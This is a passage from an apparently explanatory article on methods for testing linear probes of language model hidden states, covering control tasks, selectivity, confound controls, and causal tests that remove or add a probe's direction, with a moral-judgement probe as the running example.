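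Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe.

For a moral probe, researchers could randomly label each verb "acceptable" or "wrong" and give every sentence containing that verb the same label. This control needs the same verbs in training and testing, because a random label for a new verb is unpredictable. It therefore measures how well a probe can memorise verbs, which matters less if the main test uses only verbs that were absent from training.

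A control task cannot show which real property a probe has found. The inverted probe in the example could have excellent selectivity, because the core claim is a real property and a random label is not. Detecting a particular confound requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes reported in the main text had higher AUROCs than their controls. A similar control for a moral probe could shuffle labels among sentences with the same verb, which breaks the link between label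 and negation but keeps each verb's balance of labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because random labels create a task that is unlike natural language and is best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. Low selectivity is a reason to examine a probe more closely, but not enough to reject it.

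### Removing or adding the direction

Causal tests change the hidden states and observe what happens to the model's answers. To remove a probe's direction w, researchers can replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · w)] w

where μ is the mean hidden state. Every sentence then gets a score of 0 from the probe. If the model's moral answers get worse while its other answers stay the same, the model was probably using something along that direction.

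If removing a probe's direction changes nothing, the model may be using the same information from elsewhere in the hidden state. Bürger and colleagues projected out both of their truth directions and found that a new linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. When they trained the new probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities, its direction did not work on other topics, so it probably relied on features specific to cities.

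*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends using separate validation probes, trained only on unmodified hidden states, to check whether information has been removed. If the removal is complete, these probes should give every label the same probability.

Removing anything can damage a model, so researchers should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, random removal affected the model's performance more than removal by an older method, INLP. Any damage from INLP in those cases could therefore not be attributed to the missing information. Mean projection and LEACE did not have this problem. The paper also uses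 a control in which the model receives the correct labels after the removal. If performance recovers, the loss of that information probably caused the drop.

Adding a probe's direction to the model's activations tests whether it can change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark found that probes with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how much they changed the answers. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic regression direction trained on plain statements about cities scored 0.13 for making the model treat false statements as true (1 is a complete change), against 0.77 for the difference-of-means direction. Their direction for probable text scored 0.70, although it classified truth poorly.

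These tests used affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary, where true sentences also tend to be probable. A direction representing truth, the core claim or probability could therefore have the same effect. Negated sentences would distinguish truth from the core claim. Suppose researchers add the "acceptable" direction while a model judges "She did not feed her baby". If the direction represents the verdict on the whole sentence, the answer should move towards "acceptable". If it represents the core claim that she fed her baby, and later layers still combine that claim with "not", the answer should move towards "wrong".

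A direction can also have a large effect merely because it makes one answer word, such as "yes", more likely. Researchers can check for this by asking the model both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this wrong?" A direction that represents the verdict should push the two answers in opposite ways, while one that favours "yes" will push both towards "yes".
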